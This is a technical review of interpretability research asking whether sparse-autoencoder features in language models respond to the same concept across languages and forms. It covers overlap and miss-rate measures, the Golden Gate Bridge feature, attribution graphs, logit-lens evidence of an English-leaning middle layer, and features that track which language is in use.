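# Whether a Language Model's Features Stay the Same Across Languages, Images and Abstract Mentions

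## What a feature is and how sameness across forms is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability researchers study how the network arrives at its predictions, and much of their recent work relies on features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, active to some degree on each input. They name a feature after whatever activates it. Some features respond to the same thing in several forms, such as a bridge in English text, in Korean text and in a photograph. Researchers offer this as evidence that the model represents the concept of a bridge and not just the letters of a word. The strength of this evidence depends on how one defines and measures sameness.

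### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers successively updates a long list of numbers at each token position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information within each position. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later layers read. In the five small open models that Bogdanov and Huang (2026) studied in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, the residual stream holds between 2,048 and 3,072 numbers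 per token position.

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them do several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. The idea of a feature draws on two hypotheses. The first is that concepts are directions in the space of possible activity. The concept "bridge" would then correspond to a pattern across the whole list of activity values, and more activity along that pattern would mean that the concept is more strongly represented. The second is that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and that models use this room. Both remain hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

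### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, the usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few active features chosen from a large set called its dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024.

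Take the residual stream at one layer and one token, and call it $x$. The encoder computes an activity for every feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights as long as $x$, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature therefore fires when $x$ points far enough along $w_i$, and the size of the result says how strongly. The decoder then rebuilds the original activity as a weighted sum:

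$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, the thing it contributes to the reconstruction whenever it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, which drives most features to zero on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the network could reduce the penalty while keeping the same reconstruction by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to compensate. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives a simpler form in which the penalty is the sum of the activities.

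Neither formula has a term for concepts, languages or pictures. This autoencoder is not given any information about which texts are translations of each other, so if one feature fires on both a text and its translation, the cause must be the model's activity or the training objective's preference for reconstructing that activity with few active features.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Up to 35% of the variance is therefore not captured by the features, and counting features cannot show whether that remainder is alike across languages. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Other groups use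 much smaller dictionaries of around ten thousand features. Lindsey and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, whose 30 million features stand in for the model's multi-layer perceptrons.

### Labels

A trained dictionary is a table of numbers, and its features have no names. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, summarise the standard way of naming them. Researchers collect passages on which a feature fires and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description by asking another model to use it to predict where the feature will fire in new text. The resulting label is often only a word or two long. Neuronpedia, an online directory of features, shows labels produced this way, such as "Olympic athletes", "border" and "political leaders".

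A label summarises the examples that activate a feature most strongly. If those examples are mostly English, the label describes the feature's behaviour in English but reads as if it applied to every language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checked by hand 60 cases in which a feature with a content label had failed to fire on a translated sentence. The label fitted the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the sentence, even partly, in only 58%. In the rest, the feature had already fired on English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the labelled concept, so the label had captured only part of what the feature responds to. The percentages are rough, because a single annotator judged the cases and could see which script each came from. Still, a label is a hypothesis about a feature,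 and errors in labels carry over into any test of invariance that starts from them.

### What "the same" could mean

Suppose a feature fires on "bridge" in an English sentence, on the Korean word for bridge, and on a photograph of a bridge. Templeton and colleagues reported similar behaviour for a feature they named after the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a feature may track the concept, with text in either language and the photograph all leading the model to the same internal state. It could instead respond to three separate patterns, an English string, a Korean string and a visual shape, that happen to share one entry in the dictionary.

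Both readings predict the three firings, but they differ on inputs outside the list. A feature that tracks the concept should do two things that a list of strings cannot. It should fire on a sentence that describes a span over a river without using the word, and it should tell word senses apart. The Korean *dari*, for example, means both "bridge" and "leg", so a concept feature should fire on the word in a sentence about a river crossing but not in one about a sore knee.

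The claim that a feature "fires identically" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the feature fires at all on each form, that it fires equally strongly, or that its firing has the same effect on what the model does next. Studies often report whether the feature fires at all and discuss the result as if it also established the other two.

The easiest thing to check is whether a feature fires at all, meaning its activity is above zero. The overlap counts described below all use this check, but it treats a faint response the same as a strong one.

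A feature's weak activity tends to mean something different from its strong activity. Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations matched a feature's proposed meaning well, while weak ones matched it less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They list several possible causes. Strength may represent the model's confidence, or a feature may activate fully only on central examples of its concept. Weak activity could also come from an imperfect dictionary, or from interference by other directions that are not quite at right angles to the feature's own. Any of these could explain why a feature responds strongly to English mentions of bridges and weakly to Korean ones, but only some are compatible with one shared concept.

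Researchers have to intervene on a feature to learn its effect. In steering, they set the feature's activity by hand and watch how the output changes. Bogdanov and Huang test sameness more directly. They run a model on the same maths problem in two languages, find the features active in both runs, and overwrite those features' values in one run with the values from the other. They leave everything else alone, including the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and measure how far the model's distribution over next tokens shifts. A small shift suggests that the values are interchangeable. But if a feature has the same value in both languages, the swap changes nothing and the output cannot move, whatever the feature's role in each language. A small shift may therefore show only that the feature is equally strong in both. To compare its role, one would also have to push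 it up or down in each language separately. Bogdanov and Huang warn that similar geometry, overlap in active features and interchangeable values "need not agree".

### Why invariance is a matter of sensitivity

Two probabilities describe how well a feature matches a concept. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. In symbols:

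$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept})$$

Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity, because the researcher starts from the feature's firings and only has to look at them. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 firings of each of four features, from 0 for text irrelevant to the feature's description to 3 for text that cleanly fits it. They acknowledge having more trouble with sensitivity, which requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. Such a sample is hard to produce.

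Invariance means that a feature is equally sensitive to a concept in every form, for example that it fires as reliably on mentions of bridges in Korean as in English. A feature can have perfect specificity even when invariance fails. Suppose a feature fires on 48 of 50 English mentions of bridges, 3 of 50 Korean mentions, and nothing else. Its specificity is 100%, because it fires only on bridges, but its sensitivity is 96% in English and 6% in Korean. Someone who browsed its top examples would see only bridges, perhaps with a Korean sentence or two among them, and might well call the feature multilingual.

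A feature can also be invariant without tracking any concept. For example, a feature that fires on every token is perfectly invariant and has perfect sensitivity in every language. Evidence for a shared concept therefore requires both high sensitivity and specificity in each form.

Tian and colleagues measured how often features that seem interpretable have poor sensitivity. For each feature, they took 15 passages on which it fires, asked a language model to write 10 similar ones without showing the model any label, and counted how many of the new passages made the feature fire. They tested a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features with near-perfect interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to fire a feature as indistinguishable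 from its real examples, against 83% for a control group of genuine passages, so poor generated text does not explain the failures.

Six percent is a minority, but the test was lenient. The researchers had to exclude nearly four fifths of the features they sampled because those features were too rare or stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. A model that imitates 15 English passages will also mostly write more English passages. The test measures sensitivity within the surface forms where a feature is already known to fire, but showing invariance requires measuring it in other forms.

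### Jaccard overlap and miss rate

Two measures carry most of the cross-language evidence. Jaccard overlap compares whole sets of features. Let $F(s)$ be the set of features active on text $s$. For two texts,

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

which is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. It runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets.

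If an English sentence and its Korean translation each activate 15 features and share 8 of them, the union has 15 + 15 − 8 = 22 features and the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. The overlap is below half, even though each text shares more than half of its features with the other, because the union includes the unshared features of both texts. Bogdanov and Huang instead report the shared features as a fraction of those active on one text, which would give 8/15, or 0.53, for the same pair. The two kinds of figure are not comparable without conversion.

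Real measurements give similar numbers. Karne compared 300 English sentences with their Russian paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B, another open Google model, using dictionaries in which about 10 to 20 features are active at a time. The mean overlap across layers was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. If each text has $k$ active features, an overlap of $J$ corresponds to $2kJ/(1+J)$ shared features. For sets of 15, an overlap of 0.13 therefore means about 3.5 shared features, and 0.39 means about 8.4. So roughly five of the eight features shared by paraphrases can be attributed to their shared meaning.

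The 3.5 features that unrelated sentences share are far more than chance would produce. Two random draws of 15 features from Karne's dictionary of 16,384 would share 15 × 15 / 16,384 features on average, or about 0.014. Unrelated sentences share more than 200 times as many, so they must have something other than meaning in common.

Jaccard overlap describes populations. It can stay at 0.36 while a quite different eight features do the sharing from one sentence to the next, and it cannot say whether any given feature is dependable. For that, Karne uses a miss rate: the share of cases in which a feature fails to fire on a new rendering of content it is expected to track. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a pool of pairs, each made of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$, and $s_c$ is the sentence in the new form $c$, then

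$$MR(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(i,s) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}\left(i \notin F(s_c)\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If 8 features fire on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and 6 of them also fire on the Korean version, the miss rate for Korean is 2/8, or 25%. The miss rate is in effect one minus sensitivity, for one surface form and a chosen set of features.

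Karne includes a feature in its pool for a given sentence only if the feature fires on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and its label describes content. This selects features that already look shared, and it favours English and Russian over other languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between those two languages and any third one as an upper bound.

A miss rate also needs to be compared with baselines. When English sentences were reworded in English, the selected features missed 7% to 15% of the time, depending on the layer, so they are somewhat unreliable even without a change of language. On unrelated sentences, they missed 77% to 96% of the time, which means they still fired on 4% to 23% of them. Some apparent hits on translations will therefore be firings that would also occur on unrelated sentences.

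### Choices that move the number

Both measures depend not only on the model but also on decisions that differ between studies and that papers often describe in only a line of the methods section.

A researcher must decide when a feature counts as active. With plain ReLU, a feature is active at any value above zero. Karne's dictionaries use a variant, JumpReLU, in which each feature has a learned threshold and reports zero below it. In the one layer Karne checked, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold and 11.6% were within a tenth of it, so most of the overlap there does not depend on borderline cases. Bogdanov and Huang use a top-K rule, which keeps the 128 highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. Under that rule, a feature can become inactive without any change in its own score, because other features now score higher.

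The measured overlap also depends on which tokens the features are read from. Karne reads them only at the last token, by which point attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Karne also tried pooling over all tokens, either by averaging or by taking each feature's maximum. The maximum pushed nearly all overlaps close to 1.0, and the average varied erratically from layer to layer. Pooling also gives longer texts more chances to activate a feature, which makes the comparison between languages uneven because the sentences in this test average 26 tokens in English and 36 in Russian.

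Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, also noticed that the overlap between translated texts grows as the texts get longer. The model may be building up a fuller, more language-neutral representation as it reads, or the growth may be an artefact of faint spurious firings or features for position in the text accumulating in both languages. They compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs and found more overlap between the last sentences. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This second result is more informative, because position features would have raised the overlap of unrelated last sentences too. Jermyn and Gurnee present the work as preliminary, comparable to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

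A larger dictionary makes features look less dependable, even when the model is the same. When Karne replaced the 16,384-feature dictionaries with ones sixteen times larger, every overlap fell by a similar amount, but the order of the comparisons stayed the same. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

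At least some of the features that unrelated sentences share are ones that are active on nearly everything. In three kinds of autoencoder that *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares, the median feature fires on only 0.24% to 1.10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes dense features, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some of these track position in a sentence or paragraph, some track part of speech, and some promote words that begin with a certain letter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes two features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that respond to how far into the text a token is and are active on about 40% and 35% of tokens.

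Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are noise from training by removing the directions they occupy from the model's activity and training a new autoencoder on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense features, which suggests that the old ones had reflected something real in the model. But dense features are mostly irrelevant to whether two texts mean the same thing.

Dense features affect the overlap a lot. Suppose that 3 of the 15 features in the worked example are dense and fire on every text. Without them, the English sentence and its translation share 5 features out of 19, and their overlap falls from 0.36 to 0.26. For the unrelated pair, it falls from 0.13 to about 0.02. The translated pair's overlap is now about twelve times the unrelated pair's, up from less than three times. A raw overlap therefore means little without the figure for unrelated text.

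The unrelated texts used as a baseline should have everything in common that the tested pair has, except content. Karne matches unrelated sentences to within three words in length and keeps their language and script fixed, so their overlap of 0.13 for English against Russian is a fair baseline for the tested pairs' 0.39. For rewordings within English, Karne gives no such baseline and compares the mean overlap of 0.63 only with the 1.0 that identical texts would reach. Two unrelated English sentences would also share whatever features respond to English and to the Latin alphabet, so an unknown part of that 0.63 has nothing to do with what the sentences say.

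## Features shared across languages, and whether they are English underneath

The best-known multilingual feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English and at least six other languages. A year later, researchers at Anthropic traced how shared features help a newer model answer the same question in English, French and Chinese. Other groups had meanwhile read the middle layers of open models and found English words there, even when neither the prompt nor the answer was in English. If the shared features are English concepts into which the model translates other languages, a feature's firing in many languages is weaker evidence for a language-neutral concept than it first appears.

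### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the multi-layer perceptron layer, so the work takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. The bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary, in which about two thirds of the features never fired in the researchers' sample, compared with 35% in the 4-million-feature dictionary and 2% in the 1-million-feature one.

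The researchers tested the feature outside English by running the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They first deleted any English in parentheses. In every sentence, the feature fired strongly and had the highest average activity of any feature in the dictionary. No single spelling or sound could have triggered it every time, because the Greek sentence transliterates the English name, the Russian one translates it, and the Korean one does both.

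Templeton and colleagues call this a basic check, since they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale. One obstacle is that a feature may represent something narrower than its top examples suggest, in which case it will not activate on much of the text a researcher collects to match its label. The Wikipedia check covers one feature and one sentence per language, and every sentence names the bridge, so it cannot show whether the feature responds to the concept or only to a list of names. Describing the bridge in each language without naming it would have been a stricter test.

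Steering showed that the feature also affects what the model writes. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest natural activity, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Neither feature was active on these prompts before the intervention, and the researchers had based the labels only on text that activates the features, so the results are independent support for the labels. A test across languages would repeat the intervention in a Korean conversation and check whether the model talks about the bridge in Korean.

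In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher who also trains sparse autoencoders criticizes the feature's name, arguing that the feature is about the bridge only when it is very active. Judging by eye from the published plot, the researcher estimates that less than 10% of the feature's firings are that strong, and adds that the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. Another researcher suggested weighting each firing by its strength, because removing weak activity harms a model's predictions less than removing strong activity does.

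This objection applies to any study that counts a feature as active whenever its value is above zero. If most activations of a "bridge" feature have little to do with bridges, two texts can both activate it without both being about bridges. The Wikipedia result is largely unaffected because it concerns strong activity.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

A feature that fires in seven languages could still have no effect on the model's output in six of them. Lindsey and colleagues studied how shared features are used in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. Completing it required the opposite of "small", and each version stopped just after an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be the answer.

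The researchers computed an attribution graph for each version. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its links estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the scores of possible output words. They then removed nodes that contributed little and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Because the graph describes a transcoder-based stand-in for the model, they used it to form hypotheses and tested these by intervening on the model itself.

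The three graphs look much alike. At the word for "small", early features respond to its meaning as a size. At the last token, features in the middle layers respond to the request for an antonym. Together, these activate features that promote words for "large". A parallel set of features detects the language of the text, partly from the opening quotation mark, and steers the output towards a word in that language. The graphs lack one important link, because the antonym features appear to work partly by changing which tokens the attention layers read from, and the method cannot trace that.

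The groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual contain 27 features. Twenty of them (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only ten (37%) had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. So a feature can be active in every language and still matter to the answer in only one or two. Counting active features alone would give the 74% figure.

The researchers changed each part of the task separately. To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features and inserted features from an English prompt that asks for a synonym of "small". The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To change the operand, they replaced the size features with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of each prompt. Finally, they swapped the early features that detect the language,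 and the model gave an answer with the same meaning in the new language.

These experiments compare a feature's role across languages more directly than the swaps by Bogdanov and Huang, because the researchers push the features far from their normal values in each language and look for the same effect. To change the operation from antonym to synonym, they set the synonym features to six times their activity in the English prompt, and the answer changed at roughly four times in each language. The similar threshold suggests that the features influence the answer about equally in all three languages. Normal strength was not enough, which may mean that other parts of the model also represent the request for an antonym.

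The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample.

### Overlap by layer and by model size

To find out how common shared features are, the same group had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets of features recorded for the two versions of a paragraph. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

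The baseline is essential because counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in a paragraph is a form of pooling, like the one that inflated Karne's overlaps.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features in the first and last layers are highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers are much less so. They relate this to the tokens a model reads and writes. Early layers assemble words from fragments and late layers turn the result back into fragments, and both processes differ between languages. In the French graph, for instance, the model has to combine the several tokens of *contraire* ("opposite") before the shared antonym features can activate.

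Features overlapped more across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference was most notable for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. The researchers conclude that this overlap increases with model size. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend, especially since they may also differ in training data.

The French–Chinese result is more informative about whether the shared features are English underneath, because neither text is in English. However, both texts are machine translations of the same original and may follow its wording and order closely. That would make the overlap higher than it would be for French and Chinese texts written independently on the same topic.

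### Reading the middle layers as words

The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku could also have succeeded because the model turns French and Chinese into something like English and finds the antonym there. Every feature that the researchers inserted to change the operation or the operand came from an English prompt, so it would work in that case too.

Researchers have looked for such an English stage with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies its final vector $h$ by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score $z_t$ for each token, which the softmax function converts into a probability:

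$$z_t = u_t \cdot h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}$$

The vectors in the residual stream have the same number of entries at every layer, so one can put a vector from layer 20 into the formula in place of the final layer's vector and see which word it produces.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers needed prompts whose next word is obvious and clearly belongs to one language. For Chinese, they selected 139 single-token words whose English translations are also single tokens, so that they could read both words' probabilities directly from the lens. They built similar sets of 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

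The three tasks were translating a word from one non-English language into another, repeating a word, and filling in the word that matched a short definition. One translation prompt, which contains no English, gives four French words with their Chinese equivalents and then *fleur* ("flower") with the Chinese left blank.

The lens still showed "flower" in the middle layers. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the translation and definition tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and spiked in the last five layers.

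Results were less uniform on the repetition task. When the model had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English versions rose together, but with German, French and Russian words, the English version still rose first. That early rise is hard to explain as a useful translation step, since a model can copy a word without translating it into English.

The lens's almost uniform output in the early layers is weaker evidence than the later English phase, because those layers may well hold information about the word in a format that the lens cannot read. The output there had an uncertainty of about 14 bits, while a completely even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give about 15. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, that this kind of decoding often has significant errors in all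 but the last few layers, because the distribution of activity varies between layers.

### Why a shared space could look English

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts in a space that is partly perpendicular to the directions for particular words. In their view, this space lies closer to English words than to words of other languages, which is why English comes out of the logit lens first. They do not conclude that the model translates its input into English.

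The lens makes it hard to tell a lean towards English from actual English, because it can only output tokens. A language-neutral representation of a flower has no token of its own, so the lens maps it to "flower", *fleur* or the Chinese word, whichever scores highest. The softmax then magnifies small differences in score. If "flower" scores 2 higher than the Chinese word, the lens gives "flower" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability. A state that leans moderately towards English can therefore look almost entirely English.

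The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a possible source of this lean toward English. Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Output in other languages relies more on additional features that promote a specific word in a specific language. The features for an English opening quotation mark also act indirectly, by suppressing features that would inhibit "large" in English and promote its equivalent in other languages. The researchers describe the result as a multilingual representation with English as its default output.

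This account would explain the logit lens findings without a translation step. The lens measures how a middle state acts directly on output words, skipping all later layers. If the shared features connect most strongly and directly to English words, and later layers shift the output towards French or Chinese, the lens will show English in the middle layers even when the features respond equally to all three languages. The two findings come from different models, so this explanation remains untested for Llama-2.

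Steering provides some evidence that does not depend on the lens. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compares steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activity to push its output towards a topic, computed for the same topics from text in different languages. The English vectors worked better than the others, even when the prompt and the desired output were in another language. In a fully language-neutral space, vectors from any language should work about equally well. However, the English vectors might also work better because they contain less noise, since a model trained on far more English may represent topics more cleanly in English text.

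The same study finds that the English phase depends on the part of speech. This counts against the idea that the model translates whole sentences, because a translated sentence would include its articles and prepositions. The study also finds large differences between models. Aya-23-35B, which has the more multilingual training data, passed through English least, and Gemma-2-27b most. The study offers the training mixture as one explanation, though these models differ in other ways too.

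*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends the idea beyond human languages, proposing that a model maps different kinds of input into one shared space according to their meaning. The logit lens showed that the middle states of Llama-3 were often closest to fitting English words when the model processed Chinese text, arithmetic or computer code. Models that take images or sound behaved similarly. Intervening in the shared space with one kind of data also changed the output for other kinds in predictable ways, so the models appear to use the space.

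English words appeared even in arithmetic, although a sum has no original language for the model to translate from. This fits the view that English words are simply the nearest available labels for whatever the middle layers represent. It does not settle whether those layers would represent the same things if the model had learned mostly Chinese.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. This tool removes one weakness of the logit lens, the assumption that every layer uses the same coordinates. It measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and many token positions. This average is a matrix $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, which converts the layer's vector into the final layer's coordinates before the usual unembedding. Readouts become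 meaningful in earlier layers than with the logit lens, though roughly the first third of the model remains mostly unreadable.

The Jacobian lens still outputs only tokens, and in its basic form only single tokens, so, like the logit lens, it cannot identify a concept as language-neutral. Comparing models with different training mixtures would be more informative than a better reading of one model.

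*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicates that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also reports preliminary evidence that Chinese characters with meanings like "what does this mean" activate on ambiguous sentences and influence how the model processes them. If this evidence holds up, the words that describe a model's middle layers need not be English in every model.

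### Training without English

The direct way to test the role of English is to change how much of it a model learns from. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. Four models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and learned from web text. Another four had 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, and learned from simple stories translated into all five languages. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language so that differences between models would reflect the training text, not how the tokenizer splits words. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

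They gave each feature a score for how evenly it fires across languages. Let $p_l(f)$ be the share of the sequences activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. The score is the entropy of these shares, which the researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. For five languages, this gives:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

The score is 0 for a feature that fires in only one language, 0.43 for one that splits its firings equally between two, and 1 for one that fires equally often in all five.

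In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle, and fell again towards the output. The researchers saw this pattern with every mixture, and also in Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model they had not trained. The model without English followed it too, peaking in layers 5 and 6. So a model can develop features that serve several languages without ever having seen English. The strongest version of the English reading, that sharing depends on translation into English, cannot be true of that model.

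The score measures whether a feature fires in several languages, but not whether it fires on the same content in each. A feature for commas or the start of a text would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues also weight each feature by how often it fires, so a layer's average depends heavily on its most frequent features. They report that most high-frequency features are specific to one language. Part of the fall in the late layers may therefore come from a few very active language-specific features rather than a general loss of sharing.

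Their attribution graphs, which trace how models complete matched prompts, give more direct evidence about content. One such prompt is a list of seasons followed by "are the four", which should be completed with "seasons". In these graphs, too, the middle layers contained groups of features shared by several languages, whatever mix of languages the model was trained on. Some graphs from the model trained on 90% English lacked the late group of English features, which suggests that even this model does not always depend on English to determine meaning. Circuits for determiners, words such as "the" or "a", stayed largely specific to one language, which agrees with the earlier finding that the English phase depends on the part of speech.

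English still affected what the languages shared. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. This suggests a shared space that English influences more as its share grows, since we would expect each language to overlap most with English if English were the common basis. The pattern may also partly reflect the training mix, in which the four other languages always had equal shares while the share of English changed.

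Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture and does not result from the dominance of one language. Their experiments support the claim about language dominance better than the claim about architecture, because they varied the training text but tested only transformers. The transformer architecture alone is also not sufficient, since the 4-layer models did not show the rise and fall. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a model needs a minimum size.

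The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to models with more than 10 billion parameters, and that models trained mostly on English may still favour it. A model trained without English shows that features can become shared without it, but not how they became shared in Llama-2, whose training corpus was nine tenths English. For now, the evidence best fits a middle position, in which the shared features serve several languages but are more closely tied to the one that dominates training.

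### Features for the language itself

If a model represents a flower in the same way in French and Chinese, it needs some other way to keep track of which language to write. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for this in its first few layers. Deng and colleagues searched for them systematically in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama-3.1-8B, using existing dictionaries and 100 sentences in each of ten languages. For every feature $s$ and language $L$, they computed

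$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activity on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is its mean over the other nine. Most languages had one feature that stood far above the rest. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, one feature was highly active on Chinese and barely active on anything else.

Because the score is a difference in mean activity, a feature can score high and still be active in other languages. A feature with a mean activity of 50 in Spanish and 20 elsewhere scores 30, while one with 10 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere scores 10. "Language-specific" in this study therefore means much more active in one language, not necessarily exclusive to it.

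To learn what these features do, the researchers removed them. If $\hat{d}$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$x' = x - (\hat{d} \cdot x)\,\hat{d}$$

is the model's activity with everything along that direction taken out. Removing the top two features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages far less. In some layers, removing both French features together did more damage to French than the two separate removals added up to. Spanish also suffered in some layers. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. Such a feature belongs neither to one language nor to all of them.

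The language features that Harrasse and colleagues found in late layers fire extremely often, some on half to all of the tokens in their language. The tokens where they don't fire are mainly at the start of a text, where the language is often still ambiguous. When the researchers switched off the late features of one language and added those of another, words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. To get exactly the right word, they usually had to change further features or try several strengths. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku work, researchers intervened earlier, replacing language features in the first few layers. The graphs show that the late features draw on early features and on the tokens themselves, which connects the two points of intervention.

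*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies models that switch language by mistake in the middle of an answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that help keep the output in the intended language. It similarly describes generation as two interacting processes, one that maintains the language and one that represents the meaning.

This division is compatible with a shared conceptual space, but that space could still be English, because a model that processed everything in English would also have to represent which language to answer in. Harrasse and colleagues offer more telling evidence. In their models, the dominant languages had fewer of these very frequent features than the others, which they take as a sign that English is a default and needs less marking. Deng and colleagues left English out of most of their analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages,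 so their results neither confirm nor contradict this.

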